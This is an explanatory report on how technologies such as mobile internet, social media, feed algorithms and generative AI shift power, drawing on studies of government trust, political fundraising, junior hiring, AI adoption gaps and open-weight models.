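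Here Agre disagrees with the reinforcement hypothesis, which Kraemer and Dutton had tested in 42 American cities. In his account, researchers who favour this hypothesis start from a fault in the political system, such as low participation, ask whether the technology has cured it, and conclude that it has not. They predict that the system's structure will stay the same, whereas Agre treats that as an open question. He also thought this approach led them to overlook many smaller changes, such as a faster news cycle and parties with their own video studios, which might add up to a larger one.

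The two models also differ on who uses the technology. In the cities, the people in control largely decided which computers to buy and how to set them up. The internet is a general-purpose technology, so people outside an organisation can use it for their own ends. Agre's example is Lee Felsenstein, one of the inventors of the personal computer, who wanted to help volunteers running notice boards for political movements. The volunteers took calls about events and recorded them on slips of paper, and many burned out. Felsenstein's machine strengthened opposition to the established order.

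### Computers for poor villages

Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, applied the model to projects that bring computers and telephones to poor communities. He argues that technology multiplies what people can already do, whereas its promoters tend to assume that it benefits everyone equally. In his thought experiment, a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher raises far more because of education, contacts and confidence.

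Suppose that without the computer the researcher could raise $1,000 in a day and the farmer $100:

| | Researcher | Farmer | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer | $1,000 | $100 | $900 | 10 |
| Computer adds $300 for each | $1,300 | $400 | $900 | 3.25 |
| Computer triples what each can raise | $3,000 | $300 | $2,700 | 10 |

Toyama expects the researcher's total to be multiplied by more than the farmer's, which is a worse outcome than the last row. Richer people can buy better technology, and companies design products for them. They also have more skills to use with it. Most people, rich or poor, prefer entertainment after a long day's work, but those who have learned from experience that effort brings results are more likely to use a computer to improve their position.

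His main evidence is the telecentre, a kind of internet cafe that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. Supporters in India wanted one in each of the country's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double rural incomes. Some people did benefit, including a farmer who saved more than $100 worth of okra after a video call with an agricultural expert. But most telecentres could not cover running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. In India they were often in the upper-caste part of the village, which kept lower-caste people away. The customers were mainly educated young men who came to play games and watch films. The few telecentres that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

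Toyama admits that research on telecentres was limited in rigour and scale. He reasoned backwards from projects that had already succeeded or failed, which makes it easy to credit a success to a capable manager. *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a Boston Review reply to his argument, points out that most projects in Silicon Valley also fail, and argues that the successes matter more than the failure rate. But a telecentre's effect on the ranking of people within a village also depends on who benefits when it succeeds.

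He expected mobile phones to keep favouring richer and more powerful people without a large investment in education and institutions. Soon afterwards, economists began to measure how phones with internet access affected the standing of governments.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch or share videos by phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Regions within a country received 3G at different times, so they could compare changes in opinion between places that already had it and places that did not. They allowed for economic conditions, lasting differences between regions and events that affected a whole country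 in a given year.

Over the decade, 39 per cent of the average region's population gained access to 3G. This lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from an average of 77 per cent. If 3G affected only the people who gained access, confidence among them fell by about 6.4 points.

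A phone company might build first in regions where opinion was about to change anyway, so Guriev and colleagues checked their results in several ways. Opinion did not start to shift before 3G arrived. Frequent lightning damages equipment and makes networks more expensive, so the researchers used it to predict how quickly coverage grew, and again found that 3G lowered approval of the government. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet, had no such effect. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without a phone, did not fall either.

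The effect of 3G on government approval depended on the country's politics. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, although 3G increased internet use in censored countries too. Among uncensored countries, approval fell more where the government controlled newspapers and television, leaving the phone as the main source of independent news. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. Actual corruption scandals, including those in the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, also changed opinion more in regions with 3G. People seem to have learned something true about their governments, though Guriev and colleagues could not measure how much false information also contributed.

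For elections, they studied 102 parliamentary votes in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. Coverage in the average region grew from 37 to 90 per cent of the population over a decade, with these estimated effects:

| Parties | Change in vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Incumbent | −4.7 |
| Right-wing populist | +4.6 |
| Left-wing populist | +3.6 |
| Other opposition, including Greens | No gain |

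The populists' gains add up to more than the incumbents' losses, even though turnout fell by about two points, so these separate estimates are probably imprecise. Populists in government also lost votes as 3G expanded. 3G therefore weakened whoever held office, which could change the result of a close election, but it did not give citizens more equal influence over the winner.

### Newcomers on Twitter

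Members of the US Congress win re-election about 90 per cent of the time, partly because voters already know their names and journalists cover them more. A free social media account could help a challenger catch up. In *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2020), Petrova, Sen and Yildirim studied 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014. They compared each candidate's weekly donations of less than $1,000 just before and just after the account opened, and checked whether donations rose more in states where more people used Twitter. A candidate who joined during a burst of campaigning might receive more money anyway, but that increase should not depend on how many people in the state used Twitter.

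Over a whole campaign, joining Twitter raised donations by 1 to 3.1 per cent for politicians who had never won a seat in Congress. For experienced politicians the effect was negligible. The money came from new donors, mostly in the candidate's own state, and the gain was larger for candidates who did not already have a Facebook page, which suggests that people were hearing of them for the first time. Neither advertising spending nor press coverage jumped when candidates joined. But the gain was small, between $3,000 and $9,300 for a newcomer who would otherwise have raised $300,000 in small donations.

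By the end of the decade nearly every member of Congress had an account. Böken, Draca and colleagues (2025), in *The Returns to Viral Media*, followed the daily likes and donations of 501 members from January 2019 to October 2020. Likes brought in money only on days when a member received unusually many. Members who received any small donations got about 5 per cent more on days in the top tenth, with at least 1,681 likes, while likes made no difference on days in the bottom 80 per cent.

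Attention was as concentrated on Twitter as in the older media. The 25 most popular members, a twentieth of the total, received 77 per cent of the likes, and the 25 whom cable news mentioned most received 78 per cent of its mentions. Twitter did give some members a second route to prominence, since only 56 per cent of the top 50 on Twitter were also in the top 50 on cable news. Younger members and those at the ideological extremes were more likely to have a viral day, while long service gave no advantage.

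Böken and colleagues conclude that newcomers gained from Twitter while it was new and that only its stars gained later. That fits Winner's view that people have the most choice in a technology's early years. But everyone in the study already held a seat, so it doesn't show whether an unknown challenger in 2020 still benefited from opening an account.

### Can anyone test the model?

Agre's model fits almost any result. A hierarchy's survival can be explained by amplified forces that cancelled each other out or favoured the incumbent, and its fall by amplified forces that broke it. Agre made no general forecast and recommended studying each case separately. In *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World* (1999), he had already accepted that technology's effects are hard to separate from those of law, culture and politics, and that a sceptic can usually dismiss an example of amplification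 as nothing new.

To test the model, a researcher has to measure the forces and predict who will gain before the technology arrives. Toyama's version allows this because he expects people with more money, education and motivation to gain more. The American participation figures fit his prediction, but two of the later findings do not. After 3G arrived, approval fell more among poorer, less educated and rural people, and Twitter helped new politicians more than experienced ones.

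In both cases the technology seems to have supplied something the stronger side already had. Suppose 90 per cent of voters have heard of an incumbent and 20 per cent have heard of a challenger, and each runs an online campaign that reaches half of the voters who have not heard of them. The incumbent rises to 95 per cent and the challenger to 60, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 35 even if the campaigns are equally good. Twitter's real effect was far smaller, but it would have worked in the same way. Fundraising skill has no upper limit, as name recognition does, so Toyama's researcher keeps gaining. This suggests a more specific prediction than those in either source, that a technology narrows a gap when its main benefit is something the incumbent already has nearly all of.

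The censorship result supports a broader claim that Agre and Toyama share, that a technology has no fixed political effect. If 3G always weakened governments, approval should have fallen in censored countries too. But the result doesn't confirm amplification in particular. Voters who change their minds because they learned of a bribe are not necessarily pursuing an old goal more vigorously.

### Who controls the channel

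The differences between these cases depend partly on who controls the channel. A government can control it through censorship, and a company can control it by choosing what its users see. Most large platforms now use an algorithm to select and order the posts in each person's feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on X, formerly Twitter, where users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

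Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those whom the researchers moved to the algorithm differed from those who stayed by the following amounts:

| View | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 |

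Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, moving to the chronological one had no clear effect on any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. People who used it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

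The people who had chosen the chronological feed were only a quarter of the sample and may have been easier or harder to influence than most users. The experiment measured opinions, not votes, and it does not show that the platform's owner, Elon Musk, intended the result. He had bought the platform more than six months before the experiment, but an earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing posts. A feed can favour one side without anyone planning it, much as the tomato harvester favoured large farms.

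An open channel also needs an existing opposition, or at least a grievance, to strengthen. Where governments controlled the older media, 3G gave people criticism they could not easily find elsewhere, and where governments were clean, it brought them credit. In Malaysia, according to work that Guriev and colleagues cite, high-speed internet helped to end a ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly, although the coalition stayed in government for another decade. The new politicians on Twitter were already candidates but lacked a cheap way to reach donors. In each case, the incumbent's control of the older channels had kept the opposition or grievance down.

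Mobile internet does not help every opposition party. Europe's Greens and populists were often in opposition at the same time and reached voters over the same networks, but only the populists gained from 3G. Guriev and colleagues leave open why.

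## Generative AI at work, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or actions on request, came into wide use after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Early studies found that it helped the least experienced workers most, suggesting it would narrow the gap between junior and senior workers. But in the occupations where AI can do the most, employers have since hired fewer young people and kept their experienced staff. The two findings are compatible because AI can make beginners almost as fast as experienced workers, and employers can respond by hiring fewer beginners.

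### Beginners with an assistant

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covered 5,179 customer support workers who received a conversational AI assistant at different times. It compared those who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average. Novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34 per cent, while experienced and highly skilled workers hardly improved.

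Suppose a novice used to solve two problems an hour and a veteran three. With the assistant, the novice solves 2.68 and the veteran still solves three, so the veteran's lead shrinks from 50 per cent to 12. The researchers found some evidence that the assistant spread the best workers' methods to everyone else, which would explain why veterans, who already knew those methods, gained so little. Twitter helped unknown politicians more than famous ones for a similar reason.

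Studies of other occupations also found gains, but they were less even. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which programmers worked much faster with an AI assistant but their code needed closer review. Consultants did some tasks far better with AI, and others no better or worse.

Using an AI agent takes more judgement than using an assistant. A support worker's assistant helps with a problem that a customer has already described, whereas an agent works through many steps by itself, and its user has to say what they want and notice when the result is wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about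 what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

Anthropic had an AI model read each transcript and rate how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as software passing its tests:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
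| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Expertise here means knowing the problem rather than knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Agents seem to have made a programming background much less important while preserving the advantage of understanding the work.

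The customer-support study compared people with and without AI, whereas Anthropic compared novices and experts who all had the agent. Anthropic's data therefore can't show how either group would have done without the agent, or whether agents have reversed the customer-support result. For example, if novices would have succeeded in 2 per cent of sessions without the agent and experts in 25 per cent, the agent would have added 13 percentage points for novices and about eight for experts. The ratings are also open to question, because the same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who writes precise instructions and confirms each result may look both more expert and more successful.

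### Fewer young people hired

The strongest evidence on jobs comes from the United States. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés and job advertisements to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up fewer than 4 per cent of the firms but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

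From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted generative AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Junior employment fell mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors. They did not dismiss more of them, and fewer juniors left than before.

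Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, at adopting firms, tasks that AI can perform became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after 2023. They saw little sign that juniors had taken over some of the seniors' tasks in exchange, though AI could in principle have made this possible.

The fall in junior jobs began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is fast for automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later, but they could not test this directly. They add that the fall may be temporary if firms overestimated AI.

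*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could do, and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. This left a gap of 19 per cent (89 against 110, if both start at 100), the study's main figure, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

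The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, so the change has so far affected employment more than pay.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and may have hit the same industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They present their results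 as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect.

The French evidence also points to fewer openings for newcomers. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, examined permanent contracts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives their figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022:

| Permanent contracts | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
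|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Suppose each group of occupations used to gain 100 permanent contracts a year and lose 100. The most exposed group would now gain 72 and lose 77, a net loss of five. Someone looking for a first job would find more than a quarter of the openings gone, but the number of people employed would barely change. Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. AI adoption by French firms is still modest, and according to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), studies cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs.

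The evidence from Canada is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rate at which people lose or leave those jobs has stayed close to that in other occupations. But it measured this change from 2019, so some of it may predate generative AI.

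The Canadian results are compatible with the American ones, because a fall in employment among the youngest workers in a few occupations can be too small to show in a national total. The American estimates may also overstate the loss. If a junior worker whom an adopting firm would once have hired finds a job at a firm in the comparison group, employment falls at the first firm and rises at the second. This widens the measured gap between them even though nobody is out of work. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their results cannot simply be scaled up to the whole economy.

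The studies agree most on how the change happened. In the United States, France and Canada, hiring weakened, but people who already had jobs mostly kept them. The incumbents here are people with a job and some experience, and the outsiders are people looking for their first job.

### Who uses AI and who directs it

Senior people use AI at work more than their subordinates do, even though beginners gained most in the support study. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. By the end of that period, just over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with just over 20 per cent of employees who managed no one. Nearly 46 per cent of people earning $180,000 or more used it frequently, while about 19 per cent of those earning less than $48,000 did.

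Differences in the work people do explain part of the gap in AI use, since a hotel cleaner has less use for a chatbot than a manager does. But employees were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week if they thought their organisation had a clear plan for it. Frequent users without such a plan reported more burnout, and a clear plan offset about two-thirds of the difference. Even the benefit junior employees get from AI therefore seems to depend partly on managers, although people who already like AI may be more likely to say their employer has a clear plan.

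A similar pattern appears in universities. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that only 20 per cent used coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use them, and twice as many researchers with typically male names as with typically female names did so.

None of these surveys compares a junior and a senior doing the same kind of work for the same employer. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) does so using more than 12 million American reviews from Glassdoor, where employees anonymously describe the good and bad sides of their workplace. Keum and Wang estimated each reviewer's rank from their job title, on a seven-step scale from entry level to senior executive, and then compared people in the same firm, year and occupation.

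Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more favourably than junior ones. They tended to connect it with business strategy, innovation and productivity, whereas juniors connected it with their skills, careers and relationships at work. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often people mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to it did. Most studies measure exposure by occupation, so they give a senior partner and a first-year lawyer the same score and miss this difference.

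The reviews measure how much AI matters to people, which may differ from how much they use it. Directors might mention any fashionable technology more than their staff do, because strategy is part of their job. Mentions of outsourcing and older kinds of automation showed the same pattern, though more weakly. People choose whether to write a review, so the reviewers may not be typical. To address the possibility that juniors are gloomier about everything, Keum and Wang compared the tone of sentences about AI with the rest of the same review. They make no claim about cause and effect.

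### What happens to the time saved

Keum and Wang use rank to reconcile the two findings. Juniors may gain more on each task, but seniors decide whether to adopt AI and how to use the gain. A manager whose staff become faster can raise their pay, raise their quotas or employ fewer of them. Keum and Wang argue that seniors benefit in each case, because the work costs less or there is more of it to take credit for. Their argument is close to the reinforcement hypothesis that Kraemer and Dutton tested in American cities, and Keum and Wang cite Noble's work on machine tools as an earlier example.

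Managers don't have a completely free choice, because the number of juniors they need also depends on how much more work customers want when it becomes cheaper. The rebound formula gives a rough idea. Suppose that ten juniors become 34 per cent more productive, like the novices in the support study, and that the price of their work falls in line with the time it takes:

| Elasticity of demand | Juniors needed |
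|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 11.6 |

If the employer keeps the saving instead of cutting the price, demand does not grow, and the first row applies however elastic demand is. Senior people also set the price. A competitor could force them to cut it, which would reduce the profit and, if demand is elastic, protect some junior jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the findings without mentioning power. In their model, AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, and makes juniors faster at the rest. If the tasks go together, as research and drafting do in a legal brief, speeding up one does not create much demand for more of it, so a firm needs fewer juniors. Demand for juniors rises only if better-equipped juniors take over some senior tasks, and the job advertisements did not show this happening.

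The two accounts are hard to separate with existing data, because a firm that cuts junior jobs to save money and a firm whose managers protect themselves would hire in the same way. The two firms would act differently if AI could do a senior's work as cheaply as a junior's, because the firm that only wanted to save money would cut the more expensive senior job first.

### AI at the bottom of a firm and at the top

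In 2000, Luis Garicano developed a theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to those above them. Bloom and colleagues tested a model from this theory on factory software, and Xu and colleagues extended the theory to generative AI. Because generative AI can produce wrong answers that look right, someone who knows the subject has to check its work, and juniors can check only what they understand.

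In the earlier example, the cheapest arrangement was for juniors to learn 60 per cent of the kinds of problem, and a firm with 100 juniors needed four seniors. The table shows what changes if the amount of work stays the same and AI itself costs nothing:

| Where the firm puts AI | Juniors | Kinds of problem each must know | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100 | 60% | 4 |
| Bottom: AI does the work and juniors check it | 50 | 60% | 4 |
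| The same, after the firm adjusts its hiring and training | 50 | 80% | 1 |
| Bottom: AI helps juniors with a further 20% of the kinds | 100 | 40% | 4 |
| Top: AI halves the time a senior needs to answer | 100 | 20% | 8 |

In the second row, checking takes half as long as doing the work, so 50 juniors can cover what 100 did. They still pass up the same number of problems, and the firm still needs four seniors. But each junior's knowledge now applies to twice as many problems, which makes it worth more. The yearly cost per junior becomes

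Cost = a × z + 2c × (1 − z)²

where, as before, z is the share of kinds that a junior knows, a is the cost of teaching all of them ($30,000) and c is the cost of a senior's time if the junior passed up everything ($37,500). It is lowest when z is 80 per cent. The firm then hires a few well-trained juniors, who pass up so little that one senior is enough.

When AI helps juniors solve problems they have not learned, the firm can hire people who know less. When AI makes seniors faster, each question takes them less time, so juniors need to know least of all and seniors spend more time answering questions overall. In their fuller model, Xu and colleagues also find that automating junior work raises the knowledge juniors need, while assisting juniors, or either automating or assisting senior work, lowers it. They conclude that the fall in junior employment reflects a choice to automate and was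 not inevitable.

There is some evidence that firms have mostly made this choice. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that people using Anthropic's Claude tended to hand over tasks typical of junior occupations but to work alongside it on tasks typical of senior ones. That fits the second row of the table. However, the model does not show that firms could easily have done otherwise. If automating the junior's work is cheaper, a firm with strong competitors may have to do it too.

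A lower bar can let more people into junior jobs, but a job that requires only 20 per cent of the knowledge will probably pay less, and juniors who pass most problems upward may learn less from the work. AI at the top could therefore create many junior jobs that seldom lead to senior ones.

### Agents and senior jobs

In Xu and colleagues' model, the firm at first needs more seniors per junior, and needs fewer only later, as AI improves. In the example, if AI halved the time a senior needs to answer a question, the number of seniors would rise from four to eight. If AI halved that time again, the number would fall to about six. Stable senior employment today is therefore weak evidence that senior jobs are safe.

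Much of the evidence is also too early to show the effects of agents. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in 2025, and the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show agent use has more than doubled since late that year. The payroll data run to June 2026 and show no comparable gap for experienced workers, but a firm that starts using agents for whole projects may take a year or more to change how many senior people it employs.

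Knowledge and authority have so far protected senior workers, and agents threaten the value of their knowledge more directly than their authority. A senior specialist is valuable partly because someone has to choose the approach and recognise a bad result. Anthropic found that people still made most of the planning decisions, but that most of the advantage of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, with only a little more from there to expert. If that holds in other kinds of work, a competent generalist with an agent could do much of what a firm now pays a specialist for. If agents became reliable at checking their own work, the model's main reason for keeping human experts would disappear.

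A department head who decides what the agents do has a different kind of protection, which lasts only as long as the owners want it to, because a manager's authority comes from them. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in Anthropic's sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. This may mean that directing people is good practice for directing agents, or only that managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Even so, owners may find it hard to justify keeping a manager who has no staff left to supervise. AT&T's telephone operators lost their jobs while the company kept its dominance, and the same could happen to senior employees who don't own the firm. Part of what the firm used to pay them would then go to the companies that supply the agents.

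Cutting junior hiring complicates this further, because today's juniors are the senior workers of the next ten or twenty years. A single firm can save money by recruiting experienced people from elsewhere instead of training its own, but if most firms do this, experienced people will become scarce. As long as agents need human supervision, that scarcity would raise experienced workers' pay. Senior workers could then do unusually well for some years, but quickly lose their place if agents learned to supervise too. An early sign would be falling employment among experienced workers in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can look for this because they track employment by age and occupation and publish regular updates.

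## Who gains power from AI, 2023 to 2026

Access to AI has spread quickly since 2023, and more than a billion people now use it. But only a few American and Chinese companies can build the strongest models, and they have kept most of the control over which models exist, who may use them and what the models will refuse to do. Governments have begun to claim a share of that control.

### Who uses AI, and who gains from using it

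People in rich countries use AI more than people in poor ones. Microsoft (2026), in *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, estimated the share of working-age people who use generative AI, mainly from data on its own products:

| Region | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |

The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the ratio stayed at about 1.75. Countries that build AI do not always use it most. The United States ranked 24th, with 28 per cent of working-age people using it, and the United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64 per cent.

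*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), which draws on ChatGPT's own records, reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. That spring, the number of users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But a country where use grows fast from a small base can still fall further behind. If use doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in one country and rises from 30 to 36 per cent in another, it grows five times as fast in the first, but the gap widens from 28 to 32 percentage points.

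The gap in AI use between men and women has closed faster. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used AI less in almost every region and occupation. But among ChatGPT users whose names are typically male or female, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share with female names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. Names are a rough guide to gender, and men and women may still not use ChatGPT equally at work.

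Equal use of AI does not guarantee equal benefit. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), by Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor, which answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. After five months the mentor had made no clear difference to average revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8 to 10 per cent.

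If a strong business earned $150 a month and a weak one $50, a 15 per cent gain for the first and an 8 per cent loss for the second would bring them to $172.50 and $46. The stronger owner would then earn 3.75 times as much as the weaker one, up from three times.

In the customer-support study, by contrast, beginners gained most. Customers there had already described the problem, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow. In the Kenyan trial, the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. The researchers later put more emphasis on how owners chose among the AI's suggestions, since generic advice such as cutting prices can hurt a business that is barely profitable. Toyama's expectation that technology multiplies existing ability fits the results for the stronger owners, but it doesn't explain why the weaker ones did worse than they would have without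 a mentor.

### Models that anyone can download

The main evidence that control is spreading comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run. In mid-2023, Meta's Llama 2 became the first to come near the best closed models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. The strongest open models are now Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in days since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until the next release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.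 Several well-known earlier models started out 71 to 130 days behind, with no steady trend.

Other measurements show open-weight models lagging further behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several of the group's estimates. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Epoch's test results, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the findings of the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

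| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
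| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean some developers train on questions like those in the public ones, which would make the shorter estimates too optimistic. But the UK institute's estimate for hacking had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have come closer on that skill.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the use. For work that only has to be good enough, such as translating a contract, a model a few months old is nearly as useful as the newest one. In a contest, such as a lawsuit or a trade in shares, the side with the better model keeps an advantage however good both models become. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a similar pattern in which open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, but the best closed models keep making new and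 more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

An older model can be enough for hacking, because defenders are often slow. In October 2026 Epoch researchers reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had analyzed fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Firefox has more than 200 million users. Open weights spread the power to do harm along with AI's other capabilities. Uren (2026) argued in June that open models made the debate over restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos model pointless. If he is right, restricting closed models delays attackers by a few months at most.

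Open-weight models disperse less power than the word "open" suggests, because few people can run the largest ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 3 terabytes, the combined memory of 125 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Most users therefore have to rent the model from someone with a data centre. Computing power is the complementary asset, and Moonshot itself ran short of it. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it introduced the previous model in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot could not.

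A user of a rented open model has more choice than a user of a closed one, because any host can offer the open model and hosts have to compete on price. Willison (2026) found in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much for that model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on one widely used index. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

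Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells closed models, so he has a stake in the argument, but companies that give models away do need another way to pay for the next one. Adoption of open models is also highly concentrated, according to Interconnects, so open models may replace one small group of dominant developers with another.

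### What a few companies and governments keep

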